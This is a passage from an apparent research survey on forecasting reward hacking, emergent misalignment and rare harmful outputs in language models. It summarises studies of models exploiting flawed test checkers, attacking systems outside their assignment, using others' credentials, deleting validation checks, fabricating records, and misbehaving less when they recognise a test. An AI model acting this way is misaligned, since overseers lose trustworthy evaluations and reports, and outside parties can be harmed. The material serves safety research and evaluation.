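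The researchers tracked these estimates while training GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on solutions that used 14 kinds of exploit. They tested it on other kinds, and measured the actual rate by letting the model attempt the problems many times without help:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
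| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were between about 60 and 100,000 times too low. They came close to the measured rate only once exploits were common enough to count directly. EleutherAI concludes that the method can't achieve the more ambitious of its two aims, which was to certify that a training run is unlikely to produce a reward hacker.

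The other aim was to predict which exploits the model would learn. For each kind of exploit, the researchers fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the model would ever use that exploit in more than 10 percent of attempts. Six of the 16 cases exceeded 10 percent. With two checkpoints, the slopes had an AUC of 0.90, meaning that they correctly ranked about 54 of the 60 pairs made up of one case that exceeded 10 percent and one that did not. With three checkpoints, the AUC was 1.00. The same procedure with Claude's openings gave an AUC of 0.27 with two checkpoints and 0.52 with three.

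If the 16 cases were independent, a random ranking would be perfect only about once in 8,000 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A bigger concern is that the comparison was easy, because eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had trained on other data and never learned to exploit anything. The slopes may mostly have distinguished the exploit-trained model from the others. Only two negative cases came from the exploit-trained model, which EleutherAI says is too few to support a confident conclusion.

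The model also learned from worked examples instead of discovering exploits through reinforcement learning. The researchers chose this partly because it gave a more predictable learning curve. Their earlier EleutherAI post, *Investigating reward hacking*, reported that it was harder than expected to get models to hack through reinforcement learning. A model that discovers its own exploits may also find kinds that nobody is monitoring.

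Early exploits seem mostly to have been accidents, in which ordinary reasoning ended in code that happened to get past the checker. The researchers searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 35 of 56 exploits had no such word in their reasoning, compared with 32 of 192 at checkpoint 44. The helper's openings steered toward deliberate exploits, so they missed the accidental ones. The slope probably tracked the growth of deliberate exploiting before it became the main source of exploits.

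The slopes were calculated only from early checkpoints, so they could have served as forecasts. But the researchers compared several methods on the same 16 cases and did not test one fixed rule on new runs.

### A learned precursor to reward hacking

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning. They propose that before a model hacks regularly, it learns to identify how its reward differs from the real task. They call this ability PRIME, after the title's initials.

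In their main experiments, they trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on programming problems. The proxy reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses, and the gold reward came from a complete set that the model never trained on. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same finished solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and, if it could pass without solving the problem, how. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5, and people who audited a sample agreed with the grades 92 percent of the time.

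The model's scores on the three questions reached a set threshold at around steps 27, 47 and 103 respectively. Sustained hacking, meaning a hack rate of at least 25 percent in two consecutive evaluations, began around step 164. About a third of the exploit mechanisms that the model could explain when asked directly were missing from its reasoning while it solved problems.

The researchers combined the questions into one PRIME score, the share of known hacks on which the model answered all three clearly. The score reached 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Because the score and the hack rate both rise during training, the score might have been no more informative than the step count or the current hack rate. The researchers tested the second possibility by comparing checkpoints with similar current hack rates, and the result is the paper's best evidence that the score could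 help a forecaster. Among checkpoints with hack rates below 5 percent, the rate 20 steps later was 5 percent if the PRIME score had been low and 37 percent if it had been high.

Still, Beigi and colleagues measured these lead times after the runs had finished. They call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, and they did not set an alarm in advance and test it on new runs. They also looked for the three parts of PRIME in the network's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. Each part appeared there four to seven steps before it appeared in the answers. But the researchers used the model from step 200, when hacking was already common, to work out which activations to look at, so someone monitoring the run at step 22 could not have known which ones to check.

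Their control experiments help show what the score measures. They copied the model at around step 180, when its PRIME score was 0.74 and its hack rate was 40 percent, and trained the copies further with different rewards. With random rewards, the score fell back to about 0.15. With the gold reward, the hack rate fell to 3 percent but the score barely changed. When the researchers restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

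In the original runs, the score reached 0.55 about 20 steps before sustained hacking began. Under the gold reward, the score stayed above 0.7 while hacking nearly disappeared, so an alarm based on it would have been false. The score seems to measure whether a model has learned how to hack, but its behavior also depends on which hacks still earn reward. A developer could ignore the alarm if every flaw in the reward had been fixed, but one who isn't certain of that might want to know how quickly hacking could return.

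Another test supports a causal link. Removing all three activation patterns lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random patterns or one associated with successful coding. Coding accuracy without a checker fell only from 61 to 59 percent. But removing the patterns also caused more ordinary failures, so the researchers do not recommend it as a remedy.

### Simulating a run before it starts

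All the signals so far are available only after training begins. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict, before a run started, when hacking would take over. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks.

The starting hack rate was a poor predictor of onset time. Some models that hacked more before training took longer to reach the onset, and the same model's onset time varied widely with the order of the training problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. Repeated runs with identical settings also differed. Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that predicts a range of onset times for given settings.

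For each programming problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities that the model will solve it, hack it or do something else. It does not represent the network's parameters. At each simulated step, it randomly samples attempts using these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities according to which behaviors came up. The researchers fit the adjustment rules to a few real runs.

A small example shows how this process can produce a jump. Suppose a model hacks a problem 2 percent of the time, and each successful hack it samples triples the odds of hacking again. Four such updates raise the probability from 2 percent to 6, 16, 36 and then 62 percent. The odds grow by the same factor each time, but most of the rise in probability comes in the last two updates. The timing of the first update depends on luck, because training can reinforce a hack only if the model samples one. The chance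 of at least one hack is 28 percent with 16 attempts at a problem and 73 percent with 64. In the real experiments, hacking also began earlier when the model made more attempts per problem.

To test the simulator, the researchers fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes left out of the fit. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict the median of five others gave a larger error, 23.5 percent, which shows how noisy a median of five runs is. With only eight recipes, some of the simulator's accuracy may be due to chance.

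Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to search for orderings of the problems that would delay hacking. They trained real models on the orderings that did best in simulation, so this prediction clearly came before the event. These models trained for 96.6 percent longer before hacking took over.

The method needs reference runs in which the model has already learned to hack, a detector for those hacks, and a new run that draws on the same problems. The experiments covered two known loopholes. Within those limits, a developer could use the simulator to choose a safer training recipe, but it can't predict a kind of hack that is missing from the reference runs.

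### Emergent misalignment and signals in activations

Reward hacking may matter beyond the task where a model learns it. In emergent misalignment, bad behavior learned in narrow training spreads to unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when models trained to write insecure code also began to recommend dangerous actions in ordinary conversations (recounted in Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*). Loss and other ordinary training measurements give little indication that bad behavior is spreading.

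Testing every checkpoint for reward hacking and misalignment takes a lot of work, because someone has to generate many answers and judge them. Nghiem and colleagues tested a monitor that takes less work and is based on activations. Before training, they chose seven traits, such as harmlessness and power-seeking. For each one, they gave a model instructions that expressed the trait and instructions that expressed its opposite, and used the average difference in activations as the trait's direction. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its activations had moved along each direction.

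They fitted the relationship between these movements and the rate of misaligned answers on four training datasets, then tested it on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6 percent of its answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and gave false alarms on 2.0 percent of the safe ones, or about four misses and five false alarms across 468 checkpoints.

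Those figures describe detection, since the monitor estimates how misaligned the model is now. The monitor raised an alarm at or before the first dangerous checkpoint in 20 of 24 runs that became dangerous, which is the relevant result for advance warning. An alarm at that checkpoint gives no notice, but a developer can still use it to decide when to run the resource-intensive tests.

The false-alarm rate may also be higher in practice, because all 12 safe runs used a single dataset that hardly moved the activations. On another dataset with matched harmless and harmful examples, the harmless training also moved the activations substantially, though the pattern across the seven traits still distinguished harmless from harmful training. One direction alone would not have been enough, since two Llama runs that had moved equally far along the main direction of change gave misaligned answers 4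 percent and 29 percent of the time. The researchers warn that the monitor may need refitting when the model or the training method changes.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained Falcon, Llama and Qwen models on mixtures in which 5, 10, 50 or 90 percent of the examples showed reward hacking. They trained their monitor only on activations from models whose mixtures had 0 or 100 percent such examples. The monitor's average score rose with the percentage in all three families, although it leveled off at higher percentages in Qwen.

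They compared the monitor with a behavioral test in which GPT-4o judged the models' answers. The measure of agreement is the F1 score, which is 1 if the monitor flags exactly the answers that GPT-4o labeled as hacks and falls with misses and false alarms. At a dose of 5 percent, the F1 score was 0.76 for Llama, 0.90 for Qwen and 0.91 for Falcon. At 50 percent, it was between 0.87 and 0.95.

This makes activations a reasonable substitute for judging answers, even at low doses. But it doesn't show that activations reveal hacking the judge would have missed, because the researchers treated the judge's verdict as the truth. The steady rise with dose is also weaker evidence than it appears. The monitor learned to tell which of two datasets a model had trained on, so its score should rise as the mixture moves from one to the other, even if behavior changes only above some threshold.

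Wilhelm and colleagues describe activations as an earlier signal than outputs within a single response. In Llama, the hacking signal was strongest near the start of the model's reasoning, while in Qwen it grew toward the end. A monitor that read only the first part of a response would therefore give more warning with Llama than with Qwen. Neither pattern indicates when during training a model will start to hack.

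Other internal measurements have been less reliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tracked the size of the gradients and the similarity between successive changes to the weights. Both sometimes shifted, but not consistently when behavior changed. The study also found that apparent recoveries from misalignment depended largely on the length of the training responses. When the lengths were made equal, models again went back and forth between aligned and misaligned behavior. A signal fitted to such data might track response length.

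### Warning signs in ordinary behavior

A milder fault might also be an early sign of a worse one. The study *Emergent Misalignment* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data containing different amounts of bad material, and tested every checkpoint for hallucination (making things up) and malicious behavior. In the medical runs, hallucination rose 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious traits appeared, but in the mathematical runs, hallucination rose and malicious traits never appeared.

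A developer who treated hallucination as a warning of malice would have had useful notice in medicine but a false alarm in mathematics. As with Howe's induction alarm, the early change can occur for reasons unrelated to the later one. A model trained on false answers may learn to give false answers whether or not it also becomes malicious. The study found the delay by examining completed runs, and two subjects are too few to show which kinds of training data produce malice after hallucination.

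A developer may not need an early warning if the model learns its task before it becomes misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved a checkpoint every five steps while training models to write insecure code, and tested each checkpoint for coding skill and misalignment. On average, the models had acquired 93 percent of the coding skill before emergent misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment entirely while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill.

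These stopping points also came from looking back over the runs. But a developer who saves checkpoints can do the same by testing for misalignment during training and returning to an earlier checkpoint when it appears. The developer then only needs to detect misalignment promptly, not predict it. This method would be less useful if the behavior were too rare for the test to detect, or if the model learned the useful skill only after the misalignment appeared.

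### When reward hacking does not spread

Beigi and colleagues report that their PRIME score, measured only on programming problems, also tracked misalignment on unrelated questions. The score accounted for 77 percent of the variation in that misalignment between checkpoints, and it began to rise about 45 steps earlier. Because both grow during training, they could correlate for that reason alone, so the earlier rise is more useful for forecasting. That result also comes from completed runs, all in the same programming setting.

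Other experiments suggest that the connection is much less regular. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to reward hack in the company's training environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained two sizes of Olmo and two of GPT-OSS on programming problems with flawed checkers.

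In one version, the prompt described the flaws but asked the model not to exploit them. All four models learned to hack under most settings. Misalignment on other tests was low and uneven, averaging 4 to 6 percent in the most misaligned runs. For the largest model, GPT-OSS-120b, it was barely higher than in a comparison run with the flaws disabled.

In another version, the models learned about the flaws from about 70,000 artificial documents before reinforcement learning began. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. One run of the smaller Olmo had an average misalignment rate of 12.8 percent across six tests, among the highest in the study. Of those 12.8 points, 10.8 came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which it failed 65 percent of the time. The same model gave misaligned answers only 2.5 percent of the time on the questions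 that Betley's team had used to discover emergent misalignment.

The comparison runs make the cause harder to establish. The smaller Olmo became slightly more misaligned even when it had no opportunity to hack, so its increase in misalignment was not clearly significant. In the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS-120b, the documents alone raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning. When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the prompts, GPT-OSS-120b learned to hack, but its misalignment rate fell significantly.

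These results are evidence against using the hack rate alone to forecast wider misalignment, but a more specific predictor, such as how a model reasons about its hacks, could still work. The researchers suspect this reasoning matters, because some of their models hacked without mentioning it in their reasoning. They published their trained models, so others could test whether the PRIME score or Nghiem's seven traits would have identified the ones that became misaligned.

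## Predicting rare behavior after release from small tests

As in the earlier example, a model that does something harmful once in a million queries may never do it in testing but should do it about 10 times in 10 million uses. More generally, if each query independently has a chance p of producing some behavior, the chance of seeing it at least once in n queries is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − exp(−np).

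If a behavior has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each use, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing it. After release, the chance that it occurs at least once is about 10 percent over 100,000 uses and 63 percent over 1 million. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training, that fails in thousands of tests but works after a million attempts.

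For this kind of jump, forecasters know the link function exactly and can estimate n, the number of uses, from the expected number of users. They don't know p, the probability of the behavior per use, and can learn little about it from a test that finds no cases. If 1,000 tests show no cases, a developer can be 95 percent confident only that p is below 0.3 percent, which still allows up to 30,000 cases in 10 million uses.

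### Elicitation probability

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from each test query by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behavior. An ordinary test that samples one answer per query might record a refusal for two queries, even if one would produce a harmful answer once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion.

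A model that refuses a harmful question often still has a small chance of giving a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the questions. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

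These figures may be too high, because another language model judged the answers. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a question that never produced a harmful answer would have a 63 percent chance of at least one flag across 10,000 answers.

Jones and colleagues used elicitation probabilities to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n queries. The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50 percent. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behavior when the model answers each once. Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is low. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.00001, the chance that at least one produces the behavior is 63 percent.

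### Extrapolating the largest value

The largest elicitation probability tends to grow with the number of queries, because a larger sample is more likely to include unusual ones. Among 100 queries, the largest value is typically near the level that one query in 100 exceeds. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast worst-query risk for a deployment of n queries by estimating the level that one query in n exceeds.

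Jones and colleagues rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima. Its central result, which *Forecasting extreme outcomes* explains in plain terms, concerns the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution. If the distribution of this maximum converges as the number of draws grows, it must converge to one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the share of draws above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises.

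The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

Probabilities of 0.000001, 0.01 and 0.5 become scores of −2.6, −1.5 and 0.4. Unlike a probability, the score has no upper limit. For each of the ten highest scores, the researchers then calculate S, the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line:

log S = aψ + b,

where a is negative. For a deployment of n queries, they set S to 1/n. Solving for the score gives

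ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

(The paper prints this formula with the sign of b reversed, apparently by mistake.) Converting the score back into a probability gives

p(n) = exp(−C / n^k),

where k = −1/a and C = exp(b/a). This is the same kind of curve that relates model size to per-token accuracy, with the number of queries in place of the number of parameters. Jones and colleagues in fact justify the Gumbel assumption partly by analogy with scaling laws, since searching through more queries for one that works is a form of optimization. The analogy makes the formula plausible but doesn't prove it.

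In the following invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that one in 100 exceeds a level of 0.000001 and one in 1,000 exceeds 0.0001. The other rows are forecasts.

| Queries, n | Score, ψ | Largest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | −1.00 | 0.065 |
| 10 million | −0.60 | 0.16 |

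If the developer had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries, all 1,000 answers would almost certainly have been harmless. Yet the worst of 10 million queries is forecast to produce the behavior about one time in six.

The score rises by 0.41 with each tenfold increase in n, but ten data points are too few to estimate this slope precisely. The largest probability among 10 million queries would be 6 percent if the true slope were 0.3 and 29 percent if it were 0.5.

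### Accuracy on held-out queries

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues wrote 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training generated 100,000 queries per question, each meant to draw out the answer. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, or of a keyword within it, because this takes a single calculation instead of thousands of samples.

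They also studied how Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. One of the two options in each question was to seek power, resist being shut down, or copy the model's weights or other important information elsewhere.

To forecast worst-query risk, the researchers split the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, so it extrapolated from typical queries instead of the most dangerous ones. The paper gives average errors in powers of ten, which the table converts into the factor by which a forecast was typically off.

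| Forecast | Extreme value method | Bell-curve baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful sentence | 50 | 240 |
| Behavior frequency, harmful keyword | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence | 19 | 330 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choice | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Behavior frequency, misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

The extreme value method did better in every row, but a typical error of a factor of 50 is large. Jones and colleagues also report that 72 percent of forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28 percent must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries made the typical error almost five times smaller.

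The extreme value method underestimated the worst-query risk of the harmful sentence 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The errors for misaligned choices were small partly because some system prompts in the test sets already led the model to choose the misaligned option, which made the problem easier. When no prompt in a test set did, the typical error rose to a factor of 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the baseline. The two methods performed similarly when the researchers combined each system prompt's results over ten questions.

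A smaller experiment came closer to measuring harmful answers directly. The researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained the keyword. Their predictions of the worst-query risk for up to 10,000 queries were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that the highest value in the test set would not change. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50 percent in the test set but above 50 percent in the larger set, the method predicted this 75 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues don't give the false-alarm rate for these predictions.

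### Estimating smaller probabilities

Angell and colleagues criticize using a fixed sentence because a model can phrase the same dangerous information in many ways. They instead estimate the probability of any answer a judge considers harmful. They alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change with importance sampling, the technique EleutherAI used for rare exploits. With 1,000 samples per question, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method requires access to the model's weights.

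They also predicted the worst-query risk for new queries. They had another model reword 309 of the harmful questions 25 times each, estimated the risk on 30 percent of the rewordings, and accurately predicted the chance that the worst query among the rest would exceed various thresholds. But the remaining set was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split would put rewordings of the same question in both. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well the predictions hold when extrapolated a thousandfold.

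Another approach breaks a rare event into several more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, send a model random prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, generate variations on them, and repeat. If each round keeps the top tenth, six rounds reach behavior with a probability of one in a million. They use this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. However, they construct their prompts from another model's token embeddings, so the prompts needn't resemble anything a user would write. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often the behavior will occur after release.

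The best method can also depend on which mistakes matter most. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small transformers. Their own method usually did best when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, but an older method could do better when they penalized underestimates much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate.

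Checking any of these methods requires knowing the true probability, which takes a huge number of samples. *PosteriorBench* (2026) sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a small Qwen model and labeled them for seven behaviors, such as using profanity. A behavior that occurs once in a million responses should appear about 50 times per prompt. Doing the same for a large model would cost far more.

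### Whether the test reaches the tail

The straight line should hold only for sufficiently extreme queries, and a small test may not contain any. For example, the ten highest scores out of 100 are only the top tenth. In the experiment with sampled answers, Jones and colleagues found that many but not all of the behaviors followed the expected line at the extreme end.

A rare kind of query could also behave differently from the rest. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses an unusual phrasing that produces harmful answers 90 percent of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98 percent chance of containing none, so the fitted line would describe only the other queries. Ten million queries after release would include about 200. Hu and colleagues faced a similar problem across model sizes, since in larger models a second circuit might overtake the one that determined the small models' results.

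Rewording a question can change the estimated chance of a harmful answer by a factor of about 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to one question about making people feel inferior because of their gender 1.4 times in 10 million. For one rewording with the same meaning, the estimate was 1.4 times in 1,000. This was the most harmful of 25 rewordings, so it doesn't show the effect of a typical change. EleutherAI also found that estimates as low as the first can be far too low.

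### Whether later queries resemble the test

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, so they tested the effect of more queries but not of different kinds of queries. They suggest that developers take test queries from past usage or a small trial release.

OpenAI has used a simpler forecasting method to test how well past conversations represent later ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between ChatGPT users and an older model and had a newer model write the next reply. They counted how often these replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, and compared the rates with those in real conversations after the newer model's release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's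 release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. But many rates hardly changed between models, and for GPT-5.4 the simulation was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It did better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

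The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own users' conversations. Differences between these replies and the real ones must come from an unrealistic simulation, because the users' messages are the same. Differences between GPT-5.4's replies to old and new conversations show the effect of changes in what users ask. Changes in the conversations alone would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5, so most of the error in calculator hacking came from the simulation.

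This is good evidence that recent conversations can stand in for later ones when the new model is similar to the old one. Williams and colleagues warn that it doesn't show what would happen if a model gained major new features. They also excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, and simulated only one reply at a time.

The study counts misbehavior directly, so it doesn't test the extrapolation by Jones and colleagues. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million conversations. A developer could try to combine the two methods by estimating elicitation probabilities for real conversations and extrapolating from the highest ones.

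### Users who adapt

The extreme value forecast treats each query as an independent draw, but people trying to misuse a model learn from earlier attempts. They can reword a question the model refused or share a jailbreak that worked. In the invented example above, the worst of 1 million queries produces a harmful answer 6.5 percent of the time. If 50 people copy that query, the chance that at least one gets a harmful answer is about 97 percent. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they modeled only attackers who don't adapt, and they leave changes in the queries to later work.

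Jones and colleagues also propose tracking the maximum elicitation probability during deployment. A developer would update the fitted line as new queries arrived and use it to forecast how long the deployment could continue at low risk. In the example, a developer who wanted to act before any query's elicitation probability reached 1.7 percent would have about 100,000 queries, or 20 days at 5,000 queries a day. If a query reached that level after only 10,000 queries, the developer would learn within two days that the original forecast had underestimated the probability.

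Monitoring would make the forecast less vulnerable to gradual changes in what users ask. It still couldn't account for a new kind of jailbreak before anyone tried it, and Jones and colleagues have not tested the proposal on a live product. It could also take a lot of computation. Measuring an elicitation probability of 0.0001 by ordinary sampling takes at least 10,000 answers per query, so monitoring 5,000 queries a day would take at least 50 million extra answers daily. The researchers suggest importance sampling to reduce that number, and another option is to stop sampling early for queries whose elicitation probabilities are unlikely to be among the highest.

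## Why alignment properties are harder to forecast than abilities

A forecast of rare behavior assumes that a model will treat users' queries as it treated similar queries in testing. This assumption is fairly safe for abilities. A model can hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, but it can't fake one that it lacks, so a high score is good evidence. Alignment depends on dispositions, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, and a high score is much weaker evidence of these. A model that tells the truth in a thousand tests has shown that it can be honest, but it may still lie in a situation that no test covered.

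### No agreed measure of good behavior

Researchers can't check whether a model did what people wanted the way they can check whether it added two numbers correctly. The overoptimization experiments used a gold reward model in place of human judgment, and developers also use language models to evaluate their products' behavior.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees. Each model wrote the next turn of each task, and an automated monitor rated any misaligned behavior from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at severity 3 or above and Sol 73 times. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Milder flags also fell overall, but flags for searching for credentials rose.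 Someone who considered credential searching the most dangerous category could conclude from the same data that Astra was worse.

The best reply is to measure specific acts that almost everyone would call failures. In one OpenAI test, researchers gave agents extremely hard cybersecurity problems and hid a second copy of each answer in a system outside the assignment. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 percent of attempts, and Astra never did. Counting these attacks doesn't require a theory of human values, and a forecaster can treat the rate much like a score on an ability test.

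However, narrow measures may reveal little about similar situations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also gave Astra hard cybersecurity tasks, in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get harmful code accepted into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI's test and AISI's both concern whether a model stays within its assignment, but the failure rate was zero in OpenAI's test and 12 percent in AISI's first set of runs.

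### Tests written after the failure

OpenAI developed its test with the hidden answers only after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that OpenAI's models had become focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation and tried to access information about it. Sol's result of 55.4 percent therefore came too late to help anyone foresee that incident.

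Other tests of Astra also drew on past incidents. AISI based its simulation on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects. OpenAI based its tests of unwanted communication between agents on the Hugging Face incident, and it has increased the number of misalignment categories it tracks from 6 to 11. Forecasters know to measure arithmetic if they want to predict it, but they may not know which kinds of misbehavior to measure until a model has engaged in them.

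Researchers can run a new test on older models and use the results to forecast how the next model will behave, but this doesn't help with the first occurrence of a failure. For that, they need to identify possible failures in advance, and Steinhardt has proposed a way to do so. Larger models predictably reach a lower training loss, so any ability that current models lack is a good candidate to appear in future models if it would lower the loss. This rule fits arithmetic and learning from examples in a prompt, although Steinhardt concedes that it fits step-by-step reasoning less clearly. He used similar reasoning about rewards to pick out deception and long-range planning as behaviors to watch for. The rule doesn't predict when a failure will appear, but it allows researchers to start measuring beforehand.

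They can also search for failures that nobody has named. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes auditing agents that OpenAI gives large amounts of computing power to look for misbehavior. These agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that blocked them, and fabricated records. Such a search could catch a new failure while it is still rare, provided the current model already shows it.

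### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, first saw a model mention this unprompted with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in perhaps 1 or 2 percent of cases. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) also reports a measurement made jointly with OpenAI during part of the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 model. The share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

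Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined this training further in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026. They found that metagaming, their term for reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or monitored, increased on both alignment and ability tests. The increase came before any safety training, and the tasks in this part of training did not include alignment tests. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

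Awareness of being tested also affected behavior. Covert misbehavior increased when the researchers removed remarks about testing from a model's reasoning and let the model continue, and decreased when they inserted such remarks. Hobbhahn cautions that neither effect was complete, and that a model may still have some awareness of testing after the visible remarks are removed.

An invented example shows what this could do to a forecast. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of situations that it takes to be real and 2 percent of those that it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes a share q of the tests, its measured misbehavior rate is

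0.20 × (1 − q) + 0.02 × q.

If q, the share of tests that the models recognize as tests, rises from 10 to 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent over five generations and nothing else changes, the measured rate of misbehavior falls from 18.2 percent to 14.6, 11.0, 7.4 and 3.8. Extending this line predicts 0.2 percent for the sixth generation. Yet in real use, if the models rarely suspect a test, all five generations misbehave about 20 percent of the time. The measured decline is smooth and predictable, but it reflects the models' growing ability to recognize tests.

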